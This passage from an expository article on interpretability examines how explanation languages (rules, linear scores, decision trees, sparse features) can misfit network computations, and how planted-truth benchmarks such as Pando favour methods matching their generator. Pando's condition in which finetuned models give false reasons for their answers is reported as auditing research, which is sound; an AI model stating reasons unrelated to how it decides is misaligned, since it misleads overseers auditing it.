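# When an explanation's language does not fit what the model computes

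## Explanation languages and how they can fail to fit

An explanation language is the set of all explanations that a given method for explaining a neural network can output. Some methods can output only if-then rules, and others only a list of weights, one for each input. The network's computation might not take either form. A language fails to fit the computation when no explanation in it describes the computation, or when the only ones that do are too long for anyone to use. The method still outputs an explanation in both cases.

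A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An internal layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a given input. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, so developers can read every weight and activation and still not know how the network solves its task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might add and carry, but the network had learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, which researchers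 understood only in retrospect.

An explanation is a plainer account of what the network computes, and most methods belong to one of five families:

- Rule methods output if-then statements, or decision trees, which arrange such statements as a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the inputs.
- Linear methods output one score per input feature, and the scores add up to the prediction. The widely used tools LIME and SHAP do this for a single prediction at a time.
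- Sparse-feature methods rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, usually with a second network called a sparse autoencoder.
- Circuit methods output a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out the task.
- Natural-language methods output sentences, for instance that a unit responds to the names of cities.

Researchers choose these vocabularies themselves, and may choose one that fits the network poorly. Sharkey and colleagues argue that even the parts named in a network's design (single neurons, whole layers, and the attention heads that move information between words) are not its natural units, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span several layers.

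### Faithfulness and the residual

Faithfulness is how well an explanation agrees with the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter. It also requires the intermediate values that the explanation predicts at each layer to closely match the model's activations there, for inputs from a stated data distribution.

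American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary model, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to it, a simple model built to imitate a complex one and offered as its explanation. The surrogate depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this conclusion does not follow. COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. *How do I fool you?* (2019) makes the more general point that when input features correlate, an explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly while using entirely different features.

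Whatever an explanation leaves unaccounted for, in the model's behaviour or in its internal activity, is the residual. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give it a size in bits. Write L(E) for the length of the explanation E, and L(f | E) for the length of the corrections that turn E into the model's true function f. The cost of conveying f by way of E is then

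L(f) = L(E) + L(f | E).

A short explanation that needs a long list of corrections may not save any length overall. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a limit on how much correction is allowed and look for the shortest explanation that stays within it.

### Four different failures

An explanation can fail in four ways. The language may be unable to express the computation, or able to express it only at great length. The language may also contain a short statement of the computation that the search misses, or several incompatible statements that all pass the method's test. These failures look alike from the outside but need different fixes. The first two require a different language, and they are the only cases of misfit in the strict sense. The third requires a better search, and the fourth requires a stricter test.

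Computations that a given language cannot express exactly are easy to construct. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever input x₁ exceeds input x₂, and the explanation must be a decision tree that compares one input at a time with a fixed value. Each leaf of the tree covers a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and no finite number of these rectangles exactly fills the region on one side of a diagonal line. A larger tree can only approximate the diagonal more closely, using smaller steps.

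Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves a broader result about ReLU networks. The rules have the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one", where both conditions combine linear inequalities, including slanted ones. A set of rules is consistent if some network obeys all of them, and exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for every input. Wurm shows that a finite set of such rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the network that obeys them computes a constant function.

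The proof starts with a box of inputs on which the network's output changes at a steady, non-zero rate. Any non-constant ReLU network has such a box, and it can be shrunk until each rule's "if" part holds everywhere in it or nowhere in it. The proof then shifts the inputs slightly inside the box, keeping its edges fixed, before they enter the network. The altered network gives different outputs in the box, but the original gave each of those outputs somewhere else in the same box. Every rule still holds, so the rules do not uniquely identify the original network. The theorem requires numerical outputs. If a network outputs only a class label, slanted rules can trace the class boundaries exactly, though they may need a very large number of pieces.

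### Five of nine

When the inputs are on-off switches there are finitely many cases, and rules can always state the computation, if only by listing them all. The trouble is then length. Take a unit with nine such inputs that fires when at least five are on. As a threshold it needs one line:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉ ≥ 5.

A unit that fires when at least five of its nine inputs are on takes 126 rules to describe in a language whose only statements are "if all of these inputs are on, the unit fires". Some rule must cover each pattern with exactly five inputs on, and that rule can't mention any input outside the five. It can't mention fewer than five either, since a rule with four inputs would also apply when only those four are on, and the unit stays silent then. Each choice of five inputs therefore needs its own rule, and there are C(9,5) = 126 choices. By the same reasoning, letting rules also mention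 inputs that are off doesn't reduce the number. For a unit that fires when at least 11 of 21 inputs are on, the number rises to 352,716.

According to *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), hidden units in general raise this difficulty. One conjunctive rule describes such a unit poorly because many different patterns activate it, and writing a rule for each pattern turns the explanation into a lookup table. For the unit above, the table would have 256 rows. The paper returns to the M-of-N rule, a form from early work on rule extraction, which requires any M of N listed conditions to hold. This form is close to the unit's own arithmetic, and one such rule replaces the 126 rules.

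### Parity

The parity of n on-off inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. A small network can compute it with n hidden threshold units like the one just described, where unit k fires if at least k inputs are on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, so it is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 with three inputs on and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 with four on.

A decision tree for the same function needs 2ⁿ leaves for n inputs, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and over a million for twenty. Flipping any single input flips the answer, so a path that skips an input ends in a leaf that is wrong for some pattern, and every path must therefore test all n inputs. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) shows that even an approximate tree needs exponentially many leaves to bring its error rate on uniformly random inputs below a fixed level. A leaf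 whose path skips an input covers as many odd patterns as even ones, so it is right half the time whatever it predicts. Only leaves whose paths test every input do better, and each of those covers one pattern. With twenty inputs and a thousand leaves, accuracy therefore cannot rise above about 50.05 per cent.

For linear scores there is no exact statement at any length once n is 2 or more, and the best approximation is worthless. Write each input as −1 if on and +1 if off. Parity then becomes the product x₁x₂…xₙ, which is −1 for an odd number of on inputs. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that products over different sets of inputs are orthonormal when all patterns are equally likely, meaning that each has an average square of 1 and that any two of them multiply to an average of 0. In a least-squares fit the weight on xᵢ equals the average of xᵢ times the target.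 That average is 0 for every i, because a single input and the full product are different products, and the constant term is 0 for the same reason. The best linear fit is thus zero everywhere and explains none of the variation. Someone reading the weights would conclude that no input matters, though changing any one of them always changes the answer. (If some patterns are likelier than others a linear fit can pick up a little.)

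Changing the language removes this difficulty. *On the Structure of Boolean Functions with Small Spectral Norm* (2013) discusses parity decision trees, whose nodes may test the parity of any chosen set of inputs. Such a tree can compute a parity with one test and two leaves. Calling a computation "complex" is therefore incomplete without naming the language used to describe it. This matters later for planted-truth tests, in which researchers build a known answer into data or a model and score a method on recovering it.

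Parity also shows the difference between the two strengths of faithfulness. One network can compute parity by counting, while another takes the parity of the first two inputs, combines the result with the third, and so on. The explanation "combine the inputs one after another" matches the outputs of both networks but the internal steps of only the second. Examining a network's internals does not always settle which explanation is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a tiny network trained on two-input parity in which 85 circuits each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

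### When the search misses a short statement

Suppose the model has n inputs but its output is the parity of two of them. A tree with four leaves states this exactly. The standard tree-building programs grow a tree from the top, choosing at each step the test that makes the outputs in the two resulting groups most uniform. Testing any single input first leaves both groups evenly divided between 0 and 1, so the two relevant inputs score no better than the irrelevant ones. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) shows that this holds for every measure of uniformity of the usual kind, including those used by ID3, C4.5 and CART. If the program breaks the tie by testing irrelevant inputs first, it may grow a tree with on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before it does any better than chance, according to *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020).

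The result is a huge or useless tree, which looks just like a misfit even though the language was adequate. This weakness is specific to certain functions. For monotone functions, where turning an input on never turns the output off, *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* reports that if a tree of size s computes the function, a close variant of the greedy method finds a tree of size s^O(√(log s)/ε) with error at most ε on uniformly random inputs.

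Checking a candidate explanation can also be hard. Wurm shows that deciding whether a given rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. A false rule can therefore pass many tests.

### Why a much simpler explanation must disagree somewhere

Each failure so far has depended on a particular language. Rudin argued informally that no explanation in any language can match the original model perfectly, because if one did, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original.

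Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes this as a theorem. Rao treats the model f and the explanation g as functions from inputs to outputs, and defines the complexity K of a function as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If K(g) < K(f) − c, where the constant c depends only on the programming language, then f and g differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

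A large network can still have an exact explanation far shorter than itself, because K measures the function the network computes, not the network's size. For example, a network with a billion weights may compute parity, which takes only a few lines of code. Rudin would reply that such a model was interpretable all along, but that seems too generous when the weights are all anyone has to examine. K also allows any program as an explanation. Parity is simple by that measure, but it has no short decision tree and cannot be written as a linear function. Restricting the language therefore causes losses beyond the one Rao proves.

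The theorem also doesn't show that disagreements are frequent. It guarantees only one, on an input that may never occur in practice or where the two outputs may differ by too little to matter. Rao makes a much stronger claim about functions drawn at random, that almost certainly every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This claim covers too wide a range of lengths, since an explanation that copies nine tenths of the table and guesses the rest is wrong on only about a twentieth of the inputs. The counting argument in the proof does support the bound for explanations up to roughly 18 per cent of the table's length. But trained networks are far from random functions, because they are useful only to the extent that they pick up regularities in their data. An explanation also often has to hold only near one input, and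 Rao shows that, at any given length, the smallest achievable worst-case error over a neighbourhood is never larger than over the whole input space.

How much a disagreement between an explanation and its model matters depends on the function and on whether anyone knows where the disagreement lies. Removing one rule from the list of 126 makes the list wrong on one pattern out of 512, while cutting a parity tree down to a readable size makes it wrong on nearly half. Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with its model 90 per cent of the time, a user who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong has no grounds for trusting it in the case at hand. This argument is persuasive for a court, where only the case at hand counts, but it is much weaker when the user knows where the explanation fails. A user who knows which pattern the shortened rule list gets wrong can add a rule for it.

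## How a planted-truth test can favour one method

Finding where an explanation goes wrong requires knowing the right explanation, and for most trained networks nobody knows it. Planted-truth tests avoid this problem because the researchers plant the answer themselves. The procedure that produces the planted answers, called the generator, might draw random decision trees or random lists of weights. In a matched test, the generator draws its answers from the tested method's own explanation language. A high score on a matched test is evidence that the method's search works when its language fits, but it does not show how often the language fits the networks that people want explained.

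### From generator to score

A planted-truth test has four steps: choose a generator, get the planted answer into a model, run the method, and score the output. The choices made at each step can suit one language better than another.

The generator's effect is easiest to see in a benchmark with several generators. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of small tests for feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. One generator plants a weighted sum of the inputs, which a list of weights describes exactly. Another plants an interaction, such as a credit score in which the weight on salary depends on whether the client is old or young. No single list of weights describes that network for all clients. A benchmark that contained only the weighted sum would make attribution methods look better than one that contained only interactions.

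The planted answer then has to get into a model. Designers can train a network on data that follow the rule, or set the weights by hand. Lee and colleagues mostly set them by hand, because an imperfectly trained network may not follow the rule behind its data. That removes one source of error, but it also lets the designer decide how the computation is laid out inside, and the layout may be tidier than anything training would produce. (Transformers that a compiler builds from a program raise the same worry.)

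Explanation methods produce different kinds of output, such as a tree, a list of scores or a paragraph. To compare them, testers translate every output into one form, which loses whatever that form cannot express. This can happen with graph neural networks, which take in nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds, and update each node from its neighbours. GNNExplainer, an early and widely used method for explaining these networks, gives each edge an importance score. In a test called Negative Evidence, some edges count against the predicted class. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reports that GNNExplainer scores those edges zero, the same as irrelevant ones, while a gradient method that keeps the sign recovers the planted answer. GNNExplainer does find the missing edges when it is used to explain the opposite class, so it can detect them, but its usual output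 cannot express evidence against a prediction.

Even a tester who knows the network completely must decide what counts as a right answer. In one test, Lee and colleagues use a feature whose zero value matters, such as a heart rate of zero, and expect it to receive a non-zero score. A method that defines a feature's contribution as the change from an all-zero input must return zero there, so it fails because of its definition, not because of an error in analysing the network. The benchmark supplies true scores for each input when the network computes AND or OR, but for arbitrary logical formulas it supplies none and uses a different measure, even though the formula is fully known.

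### Five random bits

A small example can isolate the effect of the language. It has five on-off inputs, with all 32 patterns equally likely, and three imaginary methods that search perfectly and have unlimited data. The first method outputs a single conjunction, which lists inputs that must be on and inputs that must be off. The second outputs a single linear threshold, which compares a weighted sum with a constant. The third outputs a decision tree of depth 2, which tests at most two inputs on any path. The table gives the highest accuracy possible in each language.

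| Planted function | One conjunction | One linear threshold | Depth-2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of the five inputs | 68.75% | 100% | 68.75% |
| x₁ XOR x₂ (exactly one is on) | 75% | 75% | 100% |

All three languages can state x₁ AND x₂ exactly. The majority function of five inputs is on when at least three are on, so it is a linear threshold by definition. The conjunction "x₁ is on" agrees with it on 22 of the 32 patterns. When x₁ is on, the majority function is on if at least two of the other four inputs are on, which happens in 11 of 16 cases. The two also agree in 11 of the 16 cases where x₁ is off. The conjunction "x₁ and x₂ are on" also agrees with the majority function on 22 patterns, 7 of the 8 where the rule fires and 15 of the other 24, and longer conjunctions agree on fewer.

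A depth-2 tree sorts the patterns into four groups of eight by the values of two inputs. It can be right on at most seven patterns in the group where both inputs are on, seven where both are off, and four in each of the two mixed groups, which also makes 22 in total.

For x₁ XOR x₂, the tree tests both inputs and is always right. A linear threshold can be right at most 75 per cent of the time, because for any fixed values of the other three inputs it becomes a threshold on x₁ and x₂ alone, which must get at least one of their four combinations wrong. The rule "x₁ or x₂ is on" reaches 75 per cent. A conjunction is a special case of a threshold, so it has the same limit, and "x₁ is on and x₂ is off" reaches it.

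The ranking of the methods depends only on which function the tester plants. Planting x₁ AND x₂ produces a three-way tie, planting the majority function puts the linear method ahead by over 31 points, and planting XOR puts the tree ahead by 25.

Averaging over several planted functions does not remove the problem, because the average depends on how often each function appears. With equal shares of the three functions, the threshold averages 91.7 per cent and the tree 89.6 per cent. The threshold loses 25 points on each XOR and the tree loses 31.25 on each majority, so the tree scores higher once XOR functions are more than 1.25 times as common as majorities. Drawing at random from all 2³² functions of five inputs would not be neutral either, because nearly every planted function would lie outside all three languages. Of these functions, at most 500 are depth-2 trees, 243 are single conjunctions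 and 94,572 are linear thresholds.

The scoring rule can change the ranking too, even if every explanation stays the same. Suppose the tester scores only whether an explanation names the right inputs. A common measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of named inputs that are in the planted function) with recall (the share of the planted function's inputs that are named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

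On XOR, the best conjunction and the threshold "x₁ or x₂ is on" both use exactly x₁ and x₂, so they score 100 per cent and the tree no longer has a lead. On the majority function, "x₁ is on" scores 33 per cent and "x₁ and x₂ are on" scores 57 per cent, although the two are equally accurate. A depth-2 tree can test a different second input on each branch, which raises its score to 75 per cent at the same accuracy.

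### Pando: planted trees in language models

Real tests combine all of these choices. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted decision trees in language models to test whether tools that read a model's internals help predict its behaviour. They finetuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small open language model, to answer yes or no based on ten named fields. In one scenario, the fields describe a car, such as its brand, price and horsepower, and the question is whether to buy it. The other two scenarios involve choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy. Half the fields are binary and half are numeric.

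For each model, the generator picked one to four of the ten fields and built a tree in which every path tests each chosen field once. Each test splits the inputs roughly in half. The generator labelled the leaves at random but kept the share of yes answers between 40 and 60 per cent. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept only those that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on held-out inputs.

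They also controlled what the models said about themselves. In the faithful condition, the training data followed each answer with a short reason that named the fields actually used. In the unfaithful condition the answer still came from the true tree, but the reason came from a second tree over entirely different fields. In the no-explanation condition the data contained answers only. This design addresses what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder: a tool that reads internals can seem useful when simply asking the model would have worked as well. They put a bound on the possible gain. Let D be the answers already observed, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it, and let Acc* be the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve. Then

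0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W adds about Y once the rest is known. If W adds nothing, the gain is zero. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits.

In the test, each agent saw the model's answers to ten random inputs. Most agents also received the output of one tool on the same ten inputs. The language model GPT-5.1 then wrote a rule in words, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 further inputs. The first four numerical columns below are percentages. They give accuracy on those 90 inputs in each condition, then F1 for naming the right fields in the no-explanation condition. The 90 per cent confidence intervals on accuracy are mostly a little over two points either way.

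| Extra information for the agent | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| The model's own stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Similarity of activations to words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
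| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Tree voting, without a language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, without a language model | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 | – |

Gradients measure how strongly the answer reacts to small changes in each input word, and RelP modifies this calculation. The logit lens shows which words each layer's activation would predict if that layer were the last. A latent is one entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the agent received the most relevant latents with automatically written descriptions. Circuit tracing supplied a graph of such features leading from the input to the answer.

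Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully, but did slightly worse than having no extra information when it gave false reasons. Only the two gradient-based tools beat the agent without tools in all three conditions, by about three to six points. The margins depend on how many fields the rule uses. With one-field rules, almost every language-model agent exceeded 92 per cent, and with four-field rules they all fell to between 56 and 61 per cent. A tree over four fields has sixteen leaves, so ten answers cannot include an example from each.

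The format of the gradient tools suits this generator. The planted answer is a short list of fields with cut-offs, and Zhong and colleagues summed the gradient scores over the words in each field to get one number per field. They also asked GPT-5.1 to identify which fields matter and give specific thresholds. The sparse-autoencoder agent had to work from descriptions of about twenty latents in each of 26 layers, which for one sample car included programming concepts and legal standards.

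To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues broke down the variation in each tool's field scores in 80 of the car models. After accounting for a field's identity and value, whether it belonged to the planted rule explained a further 55.5 per cent of the variation in the RelP scores. The figure was 19 per cent for plain gradients and at most 2.3 per cent for the other tools. The field's identity alone explained nearly half the variation in the logit-lens scores. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the tools pick up what the input is about rather than how the model decides.

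The evidence supports this conclusion well for the logit lens, but less well for sparse autoencoders. To score a field, Zhong and colleagues added up the activity of latents whose descriptions mention it. A latent that contributed to the decision would add nothing to the score if its description was about something else. The latents that gradients picked out had descriptions that almost never mentioned the car fields. GPT-5.1 relied on the same descriptions, so neither result shows whether the latents or their descriptions failed. Four other ways of choosing latents did no better, so one poor selection rule does not explain the failure, but the descriptions still might.

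### What knowing the planted form is worth

The tree-voting baseline in Pando uses neither a language model nor model internals. It samples 200,000 random trees of depth 1 to 4 over the known fields, discards every tree that contradicts any of the ten observed answers, and has the remaining trees vote on each new input. A random tree matches ten balanced yes-or-no answers roughly once in 1,024 times, so about 200 trees might typically survive. If fewer than five survive, the baseline predicts the more common observed answer.

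In the condition with no explanations, tree voting scored 77.1 per cent, against 75.0 per cent for the language-model agent without tools and 65.1 per cent for nearest neighbour, which copies the answer from the most similar observed input. Tree voting's two-point lead over the language-model agent is within the margin of error. But neither of these two methods uses the models' explanations, so the other two conditions repeat the comparison with newly trained models, and there tree voting leads by 3.3 and 3.5 points. Averaged over all three conditions, tree voting scored 77.3 per cent, against 74.3 for the agent without tools and 77.1 for the agent that sees gradients. Knowing the form of the planted answer therefore helped about as much as seeing the model's gradients.

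Some of that advantage may come from the search, since a program that checks 200,000 trees is more thorough than a language model that reasons its way to one rule. Comparing tree voting with nearest neighbour removes the language model, but those two baselines also differ in more than one respect. Still, tree voting is the stricter comparison for any tool tested on planted trees, because it shows how well a predictor can do when it has the generator's form but no access to the model. RelP's lead shrinks when it is measured against tree voting, from 4.7 points to 2.6 in the no-explanation condition and from 3.7 to 0.2 in the unfaithful one. RelP keeps a clearer lead in naming the right fields, at 78.4 per cent against 68.0 with no explanations.

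An automated attempt to improve the agents also made them better suited to the planted form. Zhong and colleagues let Claude Code, an AI coding agent, try 78 variants over about 25 hours. The first variant to beat RelP in the larger development tests added a program that builds candidate one-field rules and searches for their thresholds. A later variant improved with an instruction to start with one or two fields and add more only if necessary. Both changes make sense if the hidden rule is a small tree. The final agent scored 82.7 per cent on the car models, compared with 80.7 for RelP, and the gains carried over to the other scenarios. Those scenarios use different fields but the same generator, so they do not show whether the changes would help with rules of another form.

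The generator also puts linear explanations at a disadvantage. Suppose a depth-2 tree makes the same two tests on every path, and each test splits the inputs in half independently of the other. Each leaf then covers a quarter of the inputs, and the limit on the share of yes answers forces two yes leaves and two no leaves. If the answer depends on both tests, it must be XOR or its opposite, and a linear threshold on the two test results is right for at most 75 per cent of inputs. Pando's trees can depart from this pattern because the cut-offs may differ between branches.

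Logistic regression, a standard linear method, averaged only 63.5 per cent in two of the scenarios, slightly below nearest neighbour at 64.3. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it is poorly suited to tree-shaped rules. That is probably part of the reason, but the method reached only 78.3 per cent on one-field rules, which a linear threshold can represent exactly. Ten examples are too few to fit ten weights reliably, whatever form the planted rule takes.

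Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the finetuned models store their rules as trees. They use trees to make it certain which fields matter, and they argue that failure in such an easy setting is still informative because a tool that cannot help here is unlikely to help with a real audit. The argument is sound for tools that should suit simple rules over named fields. It is weaker for tools whose language does not fit this setting, since they might do better on behaviour that their latents describe well. But an auditor cannot know beforehand that the hidden behaviour will fit the tool, so the failures are still a warning. The successes need more caution, because the rules are short and the decisive fields appear openly in the text. Zhong and colleagues propose testing rules over features that the input does not state directly, to see whether gradients keep their advantage.

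### Truth in the data and truth in the model

A trained network may not use the planted rule, even if that rule fits the data perfectly. Pando partly guards against this by counting a field as relevant only if changing it changes the model's answer more than 1% of the time. The list of relevant fields therefore depends on the model and not on the planted tree alone. Tests that skip such a check can mark a correct explanation as wrong.

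Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised this problem for graph networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The usual tests planted a small pattern, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, in a random graph and checked whether an explanation method highlighted it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their account of how such tests go wrong. A network trained to tell pattern A from pattern B may detect only B and output A by default, in which case no part of the graph explains an output of A. The network may also need only part of a pattern, or perform too poorly for the planted answer to apply to it. Separately, a trivial method, such as highlighting a node's nearest neighbours, may find the pattern without examining the network.

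Two of these problems appear in a network whose steps people can read. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph network whose internal parts were replaced with decision trees after training. The network was trained on BA-2Motifs, a dataset in which every graph contains either a house or a cycle. It classified the test graphs perfectly, but it had learned to recognize only houses. It answers "house" if at least five nodes belong to a house and "cycle" otherwise. For a graph with a cycle, the explanation derived from the network gives high importance to only one node of the cycle. That explanation is wrong when scored against the planted cycle, even though the network does not detect cycles.

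On another dataset, Tree-Cycle, the task is to find nodes that belong to cycles attached to a balanced binary tree. Apart from the root, only nodes on a cycle have exactly two neighbours. Müller and colleagues' network used this as a shortcut: it marked nodes with two neighbours, then marked nodes next to those, and gave its answer before any node had received information from the whole cycle. The correct explanation for a node is therefore the neighbours of its neighbours, and a test that demands the full cycle penalises a method for leaving out nodes the network did not use. This readable network shows that training can find such shortcuts, but ordinary graph networks, which reach the same accuracy on both datasets, may work differently.

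The planted pattern is also not always the simplest answer in the data. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) finds that for several types of node in the house test, a square or a triangle predicts the class nearly as well as the whole house. It proposes searching for the smallest sufficient pattern for each network and using that as the answer. The same problem arises when the answer comes from chemistry rather than from a data generator. Several studies treated a nitro group (one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms) as the correct explanation in MUTAG, a set of molecules classified by whether they cause mutations. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in the set has this group, so it cannot separate the classes. Classifying the molecules by how many neighbours their atoms have gives 89 per cent accuracy.

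Rankings of graph explanation methods therefore shift with the test. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) found that simple baselines almost always beat the specialised methods on the early planted graphs, and that simple gradients did best overall on ten real datasets. Amara and colleagues turned their results into a guide to choosing a method, but the best method on a further dataset was one the guide never recommended. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a more careful generator, designed to avoid the problems that Faber and colleagues had listed. SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs, did best on the generated graphs, while gradient methods led on three real datasets. SubgraphX outputs the same kind of object that the generator plants, which may have helped it. But the answers in the real datasets were also subgraphs, so the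 match in language cannot be the whole explanation.

Later tests try to bring the two truths together. Tortorella (2025) selects patterns that graph networks are able to learn, which excludes impossible answers but does not show that a given network has learned them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features responsible for the labels in the data from the features that influence the model, and they measure the second directly. They divide an input x into parts, remove a part Sⱼ, and record how far the model's output f drops:

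gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without Sⱼ).

These values describe the model even if it has learned the wrong rule. They are also written in a particular language, with one number per part. A method that removes one part at a time and reports the drop would score perfectly, because it performs the same calculation as the test. If a model outputs 1 whenever part A or part B is present, and the input contains both, removing either one changes nothing, so both parts get a score of zero. Faber and colleagues had objected to removal tests on graphs for this reason. The sentence "the model needs A or B" describes the model correctly but would get no credit on the test.

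## Rules, decision trees and automata

"The model needs A or B" is a rule, and researchers have been extracting rules from trained networks since at least the 1980s. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* sorts the methods into decompositional ones, which examine the network's weights, pedagogical ones, which examine its behaviour, and eclectic ones, which examine both. In every case the designers decide beforehand what form a rule may take, and that decision can determine whether the method produces a handful of rules or several hundred.

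### Rules from networks that began as rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked with networks built from rules. Their system, KBANN, starts with a rough set of if-then rules about a subject and turns each conclusion into a unit and each condition into a strongly weighted link. It also adds weak links to other inputs so that training can correct the rules. After ordinary training on labelled examples, a second program turns the network back into rules.

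The extraction assumes that every unit is almost fully on or fully off, and that training leaves each unit's meaning roughly intact, so that an extracted rule can keep its unit's original name. Under the first assumption, a unit turns on when the weights on its active incoming links add up to more than a threshold. Towell and Shavlik use an obvious method, which they call Subset, for comparison. It searches for sets of links that guarantee the unit will turn on when they are active, and writes a rule for each set. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of links, and even a capped version produced more than 300 rules for each of two test problems.

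Their own method, MofN, looks for M-of-N rules instead. It has six steps:

1. Group each unit's incoming links by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete groups that never affect whether the unit turns on.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units turn on.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with the threshold.
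6. Where possible, replace the weighted rule with a few plain M-of-N rules.

For example, a unit might have three links of weight 6.1, four links of weight 1.1 and a threshold of 11. Two strong links add up to 12.2, which is above the threshold, but one strong link and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is below it. The weak links therefore never matter, and the rule is "2 of these 3".

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems about DNA. The first was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene, among 106 sequences, half of which were promoters. The 14 initial rules, taken from the biological literature, were so strict that they accepted none of the promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, where cells cut superfluous stretches out of a sequence. The initial rules were right 61 per cent of the time on this problem. On new sequences,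 the extracted M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the trained networks, and the Subset rules were clearly worse. On promoters, the M-of-N rules also beat three programs that learn or revise rules without a network. Only two of those programs could run on splice junctions, and the M-of-N rules tied with them.

The form of the rules may explain the difference. A protein attaches to a promoter if enough of several possible bonds form, which is an M-of-N condition. Towell and Shavlik suggest that each problem may have a "natural" language in which its solution is shortest. They point out that M-of-N rules are shorter than ordinary ones, as with the five-of-nine unit, but no more expressive.

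The rules also agreed closely with the networks on the training examples, at 99 per cent for promoters and 93 per cent for splice junctions. But when the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10 and 31 per cent of the time, respectively. The promoter task has two possible answers, so a rule that disagrees with a mistaken network is right. The promoter rules were therefore right in about nine of every ten cases that the network got wrong, which makes them useful for biology but a poor guide to the network's mistakes. The overall figures barely reflect this because the networks made few mistakes on the training examples. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction improves accuracy by removing weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. Those links are still part of the network, and someone auditing it would want to know about them.

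This is a favourable test because KBANN gives the network named units and a clear division between strong and weak links before training begins. A conjunction is an M-of-N rule with M equal to N, so the method's explanation language can already express the initial network, and training only has to avoid changing it too much. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that their method is limited to networks that were comprehensible to begin with. The extracted rules still differed from the original ones, omitting a whole group about the twist of the DNA helix because the trained network no longer used them. The results support the method for revising existing rules, but they provide little evidence about networks that start from random weights.

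### The MONK's problems

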